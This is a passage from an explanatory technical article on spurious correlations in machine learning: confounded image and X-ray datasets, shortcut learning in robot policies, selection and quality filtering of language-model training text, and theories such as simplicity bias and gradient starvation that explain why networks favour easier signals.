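| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

All five methods gave the watermark the most importance in networks that had never seen one, and so could not have linked it to dogs. Across all networks, whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variance in the watermark's relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had matched the class or been balanced in training explained only 2 or 3%. A developer who sees a highlighted watermark therefore learns very little about whether the network relies on it.

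Another version of the experiment suggests that the maps were responding to the size of the pixel values. Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of the colours, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and retrained the networks. Accuracy hardly changed, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of that part of the picture, because its pixels had become small numbers. In the lightness experiment, four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution was a partial exception, giving extra importance to darkened and lightened images only in the networks for which lightness had predicted the class.

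The study used small convolutional networks and each method's default settings, so other combinations could do better. It measured how much importance the watermark received but not whether the maps also highlighted the animal, which can matter. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a project to recognise 54 classes of insects, in which a map showed that the classifier was using bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens instead of the insects. Bubbles might stand out on any map, so the lack of highlighting on the insects was better evidence of the problem. The way the students had taken the photographs explained it.

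A direct test is to change the suspected signal and see whether the network's answers change. The drop from 92.3 to 79.0 shows that the network relies on the watermark, though the maps show little sign of this. The test requires someone to suspect the watermark first. A map may help with that, but a map that shows no problem is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Bubbles, boats and hospitals

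Dietterich's students had photographed the insects one box at a time, and each box held a single class, so the class determined the day a photograph was taken. Different bubbles formed on different days, which linked the bubbles to the class even though no photographs were left out. Dietterich advised randomising the order even when nobody knows what might go wrong. That would have broken the link between class and day, and so between class and any differences in lighting or focus from day to day.

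In a competition to classify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats, a contestant's network did very well at first and then failed on the organisers' validation set. Gwern reports that the boat in the picture had been enough to predict the fish. The boat is probably a common cause, since it appears in the background and affects which fish the crew catches. The correlation would hold for more pictures from the same boats but not for a new fleet.

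The hospital where an image was taken can also match the label. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% of the images showed it, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% did. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 86.1. A network trained on both collections scored 93.1 on new X-rays from those two sources but only 81.5 on X-rays from Indiana University. Other networks correctly identified which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

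The hospital is a common cause of the marks its equipment leaves on an image and of its patients' risk of pneumonia. A network that recognises Mount Sinai's images can correctly infer a higher risk as long as each hospital's mix of patients stays about the same. But this does not help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which of her patients has pneumonia, because all their X-rays carry the same marks. The network can raise its pooled AUROC by telling the hospitals apart, as well as by telling patients with pneumonia from those without it.

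Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a more extreme problem in 2021 in networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers had combined X-rays of infected patients from one collection with X-rays of other patients from a different one. Any difference between the collections, such as the text printed on the images, therefore also predicted the diagnosis, and the networks did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. Both sets of hospitals had patients with and without COVID-19, but the combined dataset included only infected patients from one source and only uninfected patients from the other. This is selection on a collider, because inclusion depended on both source and diagnosis. Two of the four inclusion rates were close to zero, so the odds ratio between source and diagnosis was very large.

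Some misleading features on X-rays have a different origin. Clark and colleagues mention classifiers that relied on chest tubes instead of signs of disease. Doctors insert the tubes to treat the disease, so the two are correlated in the whole population of patients. The correlation will persist in deployment if the classifier sees patients who are already being treated, but it will fail for patients who have just arrived, who most need a diagnosis.

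### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robot training data often come from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, contains more than a million recorded episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies (programs that turn camera images and instructions into movements) trained on this collection. In a simulated scene modelled on one laboratory's data, they told the robot to put a spoon on a towel. All three policies consistently tried to pick up a can of cola instead, a task that appeared only in another laboratory's data.

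The researchers reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and two cameras. They fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on one task filmed from one viewpoint and another task filmed from the other. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded in only 20% of attempts. It often ignored the instruction and carried out the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. As with the tinted images, pretraining had not prevented the policy from learning the link between viewpoint and task.

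The laboratory is a common cause here because it determines both the viewpoint and the task. Xing and colleagues model a collection as an equal mixture of smaller datasets, with viewpoint and task independent within each one. The photographs from farms and flats had the same structure. Recording which laboratory made each episode would identify the common cause but would not add the missing combinations of viewpoint and task.

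They measure the association by the mutual information between task and viewpoint, which is how many bits one reveals about the other, divided by the average of their entropies. Entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a variable. For two datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, the ratio is

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of four entropies, those of task and viewpoint within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the ratio is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the ratio is one third.

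Xing and colleagues conclude that more variety within each dataset weakens the misleading correlation. The formula gives only limited support for this. However many viewpoints a laboratory uses, the mutual information stays at one bit, because each viewpoint still identifies the dataset the episode came from. The ratio falls only because there is more uncertainty about the task and the viewpoint. Their simulations are better evidence. Widening the range of viewpoints within each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, made the policies rely less on viewpoint and succeed more often on unfamiliar combinations.

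More varied viewpoints made a policy less able to generalize when the viewpoint depended on the task. In one simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy had sometimes succeeded on new combinations of task and viewpoint, but after this change it failed every time because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

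Filming a third object from both viewpoints was the most effective remedy with the real arm. This raised the success rate on the swapped combinations from 20% to 75%, and the robot stopped carrying out the wrong task, even though the new recordings included neither of the missing combinations. Using another program to generate images of each original task from the other camera's position raised the success rate to 55%.

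## Selection in the text used to train language models

A language model is a network that learns to predict words from the words around them. Like a collection of photographs, its training text, or corpus, depends on people's choices. Someone has to think a person or event is worth writing about, someone has to write the page, and a developer's filter has to keep it.

The people who write the text used to train language models are not a random sample of the population. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews the sources that developers commonly treat as good text. Wikipedia has long had a gender imbalance among its editors, who are also less likely to come from rural areas. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, and 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men. Just 1% of the websites in OpenWebText supply 75% of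 its documents.

### Birth dates and biographies

In *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, McMilin (2022) used a causal graph to explain how the selection of training text could link gender to dates and places. Girls make up about half of births in every year and country. But a Wikipedia biography usually requires some public achievement, which takes education, money or position, and women's access to these has depended on when and where they lived.

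Let W be a date or place, G a person's gender, Z access to resources and S selection into the corpus. X is a text with its gendered word hidden, and Y is the hidden word. The arrows are

W → Z ← G, Z → S, W → X ← Z, X → Y ← G.

Access is a collider, and entry into Wikipedia is its descendant, so a corpus of biographies makes W and G dependent. McMilin derives this in four steps:

P(Y | X) = P(G | X)
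→ P(G | X, S=1)
→ P(G | X, Z, S=1)
→ P(G | X, W, S=1).

The first step holds because predicting a hidden "he" or "she" amounts to predicting gender. The second step restricts the data to selected text. The third adds access, because selection provides information about it. The fourth replaces access with its causes, so the date now helps predict gender.

McMilin writes every step as an equality, but only the first step is one. The second replaces the probability we want with the one the model learns, and the two differ whenever selection is biased. The third and fourth show where the dependence comes from, since we can't tell exactly how much access a person had from the fact that they have a biography.

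As with dogs and cats, the result follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a newborn is a girl are close to 1 at every date, so the odds that a person in the corpus is a woman are close to the ratio of women's inclusion rate to men's. In *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*, which draws on several language editions of Wikipedia, women are 5 to 10% of the people recorded around 1750 and 20 to 30% at the end of the period, depending on the continent. Suppose the shares are 10% and 25%. Men born at the earlier date were nine times as likely as women to enter the record, and men born at the later date were three times as likely. Gender and date are dependent in the record because this ratio changed. If it had stayed at nine, "he" would still be more common than "she" at every date, but gender and date would be independent.

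The model learns this dependence as if it held regardless of selection. A person asked to guess the gender of someone born in 1801 might choose at random, but would guess "man" if told that the subject has a Wikipedia page. A model trained only on selected text has no unselected cases (S=0) for comparison, so it learns P(G | W, S=1) and applies it as if it were P(G | W).

### The missing pronoun

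To test for the effect, McMilin used BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in hidden words. The test sentences mention only that someone existed at a certain time or place, such as "(blank) was a teenager, in 1953" or "In Mali, (blank) will be an adult." Combining two sentence patterns, five verb forms and six life stages gave 60 sentences for each date or country. The life stages stopped at adulthood because some places do not have equal numbers of old men and old women. The dates ran from 1801 to 2001, and the 20 countries were the ten lowest and ten highest in the World Economic Forum's 2021 ranking of gender equality.

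Female pronouns became more probable at later dates and in higher-ranked countries in both the base and large sizes of the two models, with no obvious trend by model size. An earlier paper, *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022), reported a correlation above 0.75 between date and the probability of a female pronoun for the large versions of both models.

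This pattern agrees with the graph, but real historical differences could also produce it. Texts about 1850 describe more male than female soldiers, judges and engineers because most people in those jobs were men. A model could learn "he" from these sentences and apply it to a sentence about a teenager. Older English prose also used "he" for a person of unknown sex, and texts that mention old dates are more likely to be old themselves.

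Whether this counts as selection bias depends on the population of interest. A corpus that overrepresents officeholders is a biased sample of everyone who has lived. But if the population is everything people have written, date and pronoun are already correlated in it, and a random sample of all text would teach a model the same association. McMilin's test sentences are about people in general, so the first population is the relevant one for judging the answers. The test cannot show, however, how much of the association comes from what Wikipedia's editors chose to include and how much from earlier choices.

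*Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) found that women with Wikipedia biographies were on average slightly more notable than the men, judging by signs such as the number of language editions that covered them. The gender gap was also wider among people known only locally. Both results suggest that women face a higher threshold for inclusion, but Wagner and colleagues could not tell whether it came from Wikipedia's editors or from other media. Other media are a likely source because Wikipedia's rules, according to *Survival of the Notable* (2024), require substantial coverage in several independent published sources.

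McMilin's first paper includes one comparison between a model exposed to a selection process (RoBERTa, whose training data included OpenWebText) and one that was not (BERT). When the sentences named Reddit forums, ordered by their share of female commenters, BERT's slopes and correlations were about a tenth to a fifth of RoBERTa's. This is weak evidence for selection, because many forum names refer to topics that interest men and women unequally, and BERT may have seen few of the names. McMilin dropped the forums from the second paper for lack of a list of gender-neutral ones.

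A stronger test would use older dates. The share of women in the database of notable people falls until around 1750 and then rises, so a model that had learned the composition of biographies should give "she" a higher probability for some ancient dates than for 1750. McMilin's dates all come from the period when the share is rising, where a general association between modernity and women would give the same result.

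### Flagging questions that the text leaves open

McMilin argues that the unbiased P(Y | X) cannot be recovered from the corpus alone. Recovery requires the hidden word to be independent of selection given the text, according to a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues. Gender affects both the word and access to resources, and a gender-neutral text does not block that path. McMilin also argues that reweighting the model's predictions does not help, because the only weight that would make gender independent of date is zero.

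Outside knowledge solves the simplest cases. Anyone who knows that half of all teenagers are girls can replace the model's answer with 50%. It is harder to recognise which sentences need this correction, and McMilin uses the spurious correlation itself to find them. Adding a date should shift the model's prediction only when the sentence doesn't settle the pronoun.

The procedure adds dates from "In 1901" to "In 2016" to the start of a sentence, then averages the probability of a female pronoun at the earliest dates and at the latest. McMilin calls the difference between the two averages the model's uncertainty. The table gives this difference in percentage points for sentences that begin "The doctor told".

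| Person told | Rest of sentence | Pronoun settled? | BERT base | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | that (blank) would be on vacation next week | No | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| the woman | that (blank) would be on vacation next week | No | 4.3 | 18.8 |
| the patient | that (blank) would be at risk without the vaccination | No | 6.1 | 9.3 |
| the man | that (blank) would be at risk without the vaccination | Yes | 0.0 | 0.1 |
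| the woman | that (blank) would be at risk without the vaccination | Yes | 0.3 | 0.5 |

In the first two rows, the blank refers to the doctor, so the word "man" or "woman" doesn't indicate which pronoun belongs there. RoBERTa's predictions still changed with the date, which suggests that the measure depends on whom the pronoun refers to, not just on whether a gendered word is present.

A follow-up, *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (McMilin, 2022), tested the method on sentences about 60 occupations, flagging any with a difference above 0.5. With RoBERTa large, the method's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on open and settled sentences, was 84%. On a simpler set of sentences that mentioned only one person, it was 57%, barely better than chance. With GPT-4, the method never flagged a settled sentence in the first set but caught only 24% of the open ones. The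 method depends on the model's date bias, so it would stop working if a developer removed that bias.

### Newer models

The most recent published run of the date test appears to be McMilin's own, from February 2024, which included models up to GPT-4 Turbo Preview. Across all the models tested, the correlations depended little on model size and more on training after the initial stage, such as training on human ratings of answers.

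Later studies give reasons to distrust pronoun tests on recent models. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that prompts containing instructions and a reference to gender shifted models from "he" towards "they". McMilin explicitly asked the GPT models for the missing "gendered pronoun", so the wording may partly explain those results. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026), models had to choose a masculine or feminine pronoun to fill a blank in sentences about occupations. Adding surrounding context made the probabilities unstable in every model tested. If adding a date changes a model's prediction, the extra words may therefore contribute to the change as well as the date itself.

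*SPAGBias* (2026) examined kinds of place instead of countries. It found significant gender associations for 28 to 58 of them in each of six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Within a model family, larger models had consistently stronger associations, whereas McMilin found no trend with size. The tasks differ too much for one result to refute the other, and none of the six models is newer than 2024. These studies show that gender associations persisted in models after BERT, but they do not show that selection caused them.

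### Quality filters

Most text from the web never reaches a model, because developers discard pages that look like poor text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual method. A developer trains a classifier to distinguish a small trusted collection, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages, then scores every page and keeps the top fraction. A perfect classifier would give page x the score

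p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x)),

where the two terms are the page's probabilities under the trusted collection and the web. The filter therefore favours pages that are common in the first and rare in the second.

An image filter that examines only pixels leaves P(y | x) unchanged, but a text filter generally changes it, because a language model's label is a word on the page and the filter's score depends on that word too. Suppose half of the pages that open with "On Saturday we" go on to describe a meal and half a political rally. If the filter keeps 20% of the meal pages and 60% of the rally pages, the model will learn that a rally follows 75% of the time.

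Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from US high school newspapers. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Average scores were higher for schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a 1-point rise, and all the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

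The scores did not reflect accuracy. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar score distributions, and the scores of essays from an English exam were related far more strongly to the exam question than to the examiners' mark.

A filter that adds up points for topic and style can make the two correlated among the pages it keeps, as happened with animals and settings in the earlier website example. If a page about food gets few points for its topic, it has to be long and impersonal to be kept, while a page about an election can be short and chatty.

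Real filters also combine features in less simple ways. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves. When a filter favoured an occupation, pages with more of that occupation's vocabulary generally scored even higher, but for disfavoured occupations such vocabulary did not help or lowered the score further. When a GPT-3-style filter discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors. One program for detecting English was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed languages, and others contained local names that such programs mistook for another language.

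Strict filters can remove almost all text in a dialect. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to find African American Language in 12 corpora. The dialect made up 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages rated as educational. These figures are rough, because human readers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the flagged texts they checked. Of 16 automatic filters, 13 were more likely to remove this dialect than the English associated with white Americans. The remaining text can also associate the dialect with one genre. In a filtered version of C4, another web corpus, about 12% of the flagged documents overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

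Whether filtering removes a larger share of mentions of women or men depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of known people in web pages before and after filtering. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter removed 33.1% and 44.6% respectively, which raised the ratio of women to men by about a fifth. Testing whether filtering strengthens the link between gender and date would require separate figures for each period.

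In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects filter scores. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three current filters. The average score on a scale from 0 to 5 rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's filter and by slightly more with the other two. Between 5 and 7% of documents went from rejected to accepted at the usual threshold. The rewriting model may also have changed some content, but scores rose in all 26 subject areas, so a difference in topics cannot explain the increase.

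Developers use these filters because they improve results on standard tests. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly selective data and found that accuracy on school science questions generally rose. But for several of the trusted collections, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting text from the collection itself. The filter had favoured the part of the collection least like the ordinary web, which was also closest to the test questions.

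## Why networks learn the easier signal

A network trained on photographs of dogs on grass may rely on the grass, even when the dog is clear enough to identify without it. In Darlow and colleagues' explanation, selection has made both the animal and the setting good predictors of the label in the training sample, but the setting is easier to compute from the pixels. Gradient descent learns the setting first because that lowers the loss fastest. Once the setting has brought the loss close to zero, further training does little to make the network learn the animal.

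In a clear picture, the background predicts the label no better than the animal does, so the preference for the background must come from how networks learn.

### One pixel per digit

Darlow and colleagues demonstrated the process on MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of handwritten digits. In each training picture, they set one pixel in the top row to a fixed value, and its position gave the label. A network could therefore read the label from ten pixels and ignore the handwriting.

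They tracked what they call the gradient ratio,

GR = ‖∂L/∂z₊‖ / ‖∂L/∂z₋‖,

where L is the loss, z₊ the causal signal and z₋ the confounding signal. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A ratio above 1 means that learning favours the causal signal, and a ratio below 1 means that it favours the confounding one. In most photographs nobody can separate the two signals well enough to calculate the ratio, but here z₋ is the class pixels and z₊ is the rest of the picture.

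The ratio favoured the image at first. After about 230 training steps it favoured the class pixels, and the network's test accuracy was no better than chance.

The direction of the change matters more than the exact step. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, of which 774 contribute to the ratio's numerator and ten to its denominator. If every pixel had the same gradient, the ratio would be √(774/10), or about 8.8. By the time the ratio fell to 1, a typical class pixel already had almost nine times the gradient of a typical image pixel. The ratio also depends on what the network has learned, so it measures reliance better than learning speed. Every training picture had its class pixel, so nothing in the data favored the handwriting over the pixel.

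### Two features and no hidden layers

A classifier with two parameters shows the same preference. Let the label y be +1 or −1. Let the shape feature equal y and the lighting feature equal 10y, so that both always agree with the label but lighting has ten times the scale. The classifier multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Its margin, which is positive when the answer is right, is

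m = w₁ + 10w₂.

This kind of classifier usually uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. With step size η, each step of gradient descent adds η/(1 + eᵐ) to w₁, the weight on shape, and ten times as much to w₂, the weight on lighting. If both weights start at zero, w₂ is always 10w₁. Shape then contributes w₁ to the margin and lighting contributes 100w₁. If the lighting is reversed in deployment, the margin becomes w₁ − 100w₁, and the classifier gets every case wrong.

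The steps also shrink as the loss falls. When the margin reaches 5, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.007 and each step is about 75 times smaller than at the start. Shape accounts for only 0.05 of that margin, so with the lighting feature set to zero, the classifier would give the right label a probability of 51%.

Counterexamples, in which the confounding signal disagrees with the label, change the outcome, but slowly. Suppose the confounding signal agrees with the label in 95% of training examples, a share called the bias ratio. At first, lighting's contribution to the margin still grows 90 times as fast as shape's, so the classifier gets the counterexamples wrong. But the loss on them stays high and continues to change the weights. If the steps are small, lighting's contribution rises quickly to nearly 3 and then falls back towards 1.5, while shape's keeps growing. Shape overtakes lighting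 when both contribute about 1.8, but takes more than 200 times as long to reach that level as lighting first took.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for the early training of very wide networks. Let α be the bias ratio, and let βₛ and β𝒸 be the strengths of the confounding and causal signals. If

βₛ(2α − 1) > β𝒸,

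then for some time after training starts, the expected loss on counterexamples is worse than that of a fifty-fifty guess, and the loss on all other examples is better. In the two-feature case, the corresponding condition is 100(2α − 1) > 1, which holds whenever lighting agrees with the label more than 50.5% of the time. Fazla and Hashemi also trained a standard network on Waterbirds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Its response to the background alone levelled off much sooner than its response to the bird alone.

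### Whether depth is part of the cause

Darlow and colleagues attribute the preference for easier signals to the deep structure of networks combined with gradient descent. But the two-feature classifier has no hidden layers, so depth is not necessary for this preference. Their experiments also did not compare networks of different depths.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much more a network relied on a shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. The generated data had two noisy features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale. On the same data, deeper networks showed a larger excess, which suggests that depth makes the problem worse. In another test, where the features were equally reliable, networks with the usual nonlinear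 units had a larger excess than linear ones.

Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, which seems to contradict the two-feature case. Noise explains the difference. When both features are noisy, one pair of weights fits the data best, and multiplying a feature by ten only divides its best weight by ten. Without noise or counterexamples, many pairs of weights classify the data perfectly, and the scale of the features determines which pair gradient descent finds.

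Hermann and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear kind, favour the larger of two equally reliable features, whereas linear networks do not. The proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. It relies on an approximation and assumes that examples in each class lie close to the class average.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to that last assumption because examples in real datasets are widely scattered. They study how the size of a group of similar examples affects a linear network trained to minimise squared error. If the centres of the groups lie in perpendicular directions, the weight on a group's direction has magnitude

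πd / (v + πd²),

where π is the group's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within groups. Take two groups with d = 1, one with 45% of the data and the other with 5%. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If v is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05. So a linear network can favour a common pattern heavily when the examples are scattered, even if it is indifferent to the scale of the features.

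A signal is easier for a network to learn when it covers more of an image. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. On the Waterbirds dataset, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown outside their usual habitat.

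### Simplicity bias

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as simpler than another if its best possible boundary between classes needs fewer straight pieces. A single cut is enough if all the cats have low values of the feature and all the dogs have high ones, but separating them takes four cuts if cats and dogs alternate in five bands.

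One of their datasets had 50 features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature separated the two classes with a single cut, while the other 49 had five bands that alternated between the classes. To find out which features the networks used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features among the examples. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect on performance, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too difficult for them to learn.

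The result was the same for images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when the digits were absent.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. When the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right, the networks scored about 95% on new examples instead of 100%. They scored between 98 and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised most of the cases where the simple feature was wrong. This result goes beyond the argument of Darlow and colleagues, because the simple feature could not bring the loss close to zero on its own.

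The evidence comes mainly from artificial data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work used partly synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there. They give a general definition of simplicity bias and show that networks with one hidden layer have it.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process in which frequent features reduce the gradient available for learning rarer ones, so the network learns the rarer ones more slowly. This process corresponds to the last step in Darlow and colleagues' argument.

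Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made the idea exact. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. The stronger feature starves the weaker if

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

meaning that strengthening the first feature reduces the final response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network trained with the logistic loss and a small penalty on large weights, provided that the two features overlap slightly in the training examples. They illustrate it with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to follow the arrows has no incentive to learn chess, although the book contains all the information it would need.

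Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured the gradients in a classifier of toxic online comments. The gradient from examples that fitted the misleading correlation soon vanished, while the gradient from counterexamples started high and decayed later. The starvation account predicts this pattern, though the evidence comes from a single dataset.

If gradient starvation is the cause, keeping the network from becoming very confident should help, because the gradient would then last longer. Pezeshki and colleagues penalised large outputs in a network trained to classify hair colour in portraits, where blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

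Their experiment with coloured digits is less informative about starvation. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, but the researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong. In the training data, colour matched the label 85% of the time and shape at most 75%, so even a perfect learner would have followed colour.

Lim and colleagues show that starvation cannot be the whole explanation. As the penalty on outputs grows, a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss approaches the one trained with squared error, which also gives more weight to common patterns.

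### When the causal signal is easy too

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) argues that simplicity cannot explain every failure. It studies tasks in which the causal signal is perfectly reliable and can separate the classes with a linear boundary, while the confounding signal is sometimes wrong. Classifiers still rely on the confounding signal in many such tasks.

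This is surprising because a linear classifier trained long enough with the logistic loss should approach the max-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training examples, whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes. In the two-feature case with counterexamples, the max-margin boundary doesn't depend on lighting, so gradient descent should eventually stop using it.

Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why this may not happen in practice. One is geometric. A larger set of examples includes more hard cases, so separating it by a fixed margin takes larger weights. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that achieve that margin. It can keep them small by using the background for the many typical pictures and the animal's shape for the few counterexamples.

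Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the counterexamples by shape, divided by the size needed to separate the whole dataset by shape. If the background feature is +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 or less, so the network gives the wrong answer. If r is 0.9, w is at most 0.11 and reversing the background does little harm.

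The other reason is statistical and applies even without this geometry. As in the two-feature case, the network learns the correlation early and unlearns it very slowly. The confounding signal's contribution, relative to the causal signal's, shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Its value at a thousand steps halves only after about a million. A higher bias ratio slows the decline further.

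To isolate the statistical effect, the researchers started with equal numbers of typical examples and counterexamples, then copied the typical ones until they outnumbered the counterexamples ten to one. Copying doesn't move any example, so it cannot affect the geometry. Even so, networks trained on the copied data relied more on the confounding signal, for both digits and small photographs.

### Memorising the counterexamples

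The two-feature classifier could get its counterexamples right only by learning shape. A large network can instead memorise them from accidental details that identify individual pictures. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues argue in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) that networks with enough parameters to fit every training example tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorising.

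Suppose that in a dataset of 1,000 animal pictures, the background gives the wrong answer in 50, and the animal's shape is too unclear to give the right answer in 80. A network that relies on the background has to memorise 50 pictures, and one that relies on shape has to memorise 80, so the network learns to rely on the background. If the background gave the wrong answer in 100 pictures, the network would learn to rely on shape instead.

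Sagawa and colleagues tested networks of different sizes, giving each combination of label and confounding signal equal total weight in training. On the hair-colour task, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test pictures. The error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training pictures, even though their average accuracy was higher. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted all the training pictures. Without the equal weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

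In simulations, larger models did worse on the worst group only when counterexamples were rare enough and the causal signal was noisy compared with the confounding one. When all the groups were the same size, larger models did better. A theorem for linear models supports the explanation, but it assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is a counterexample, a much smaller share than in either image dataset.

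Sagawa and colleagues' explanation relies on noise in the causal signal, which Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately exclude. The two explanations are compatible, since both involve a preference for small weights, but they make different predictions about clean data. If the causal signal were always accurate, a network could rely on it without memorising anything. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation would then not account for the network using the background, but Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric explanation still would.

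### Larger and pretrained networks

Making a network larger does not reliably remove its preference for the easier signal. Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on Waterbirds and found that going from 50 layers to 152 did not improve accuracy. This comparison covers only one family of networks, with no pretraining.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined much larger models, the versions of the Tülu 3 language model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three share the same data for supervised fine-tuning, a later stage of training on example answers, and all three learned accidental correlations from it. For example, they gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, and left out the usual introduction to code when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

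A more capable model also gains little by dropping a correlation that still holds in data like its training sample. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying less on the correlation can increase error on such data.

The evidence on pretraining is mixed. With tinted images, pretraining did not protect networks from relying on a colour that matched the class in part of the training data. Lim and colleagues found that a pretrained network still relied more on the misleading feature on Waterbirds and in portraits. But on pictures of dogs and cats whose colouring usually matched the species, pretraining on ImageNet switched the network from relying more on colouring to relying more on species. Training on ImageNet's many dog categories had probably already given the network features that made the species easy to recognise. Pretraining may help when it makes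 the causal signal easier to learn than the confounding one.

Models that answer questions about pictures still have this problem despite very broad pretraining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models on 124 misleading patterns found in realistic questions, and even the strongest models often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved answers for patterns not seen in training but lowered the models' overall performance. The tests date from mid-2025, so they do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

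## Correction when the selection or the confounding signal is known

A developer who knows which combinations of animal and setting are too common in a dataset can correct for this with importance weighting, which counts the rare combinations more heavily. The method requires a record of the setting in each training picture and an estimate of how common each combination is in deployment. It is worth using only if the same selection does not occur in deployment.

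### Deriving the weights

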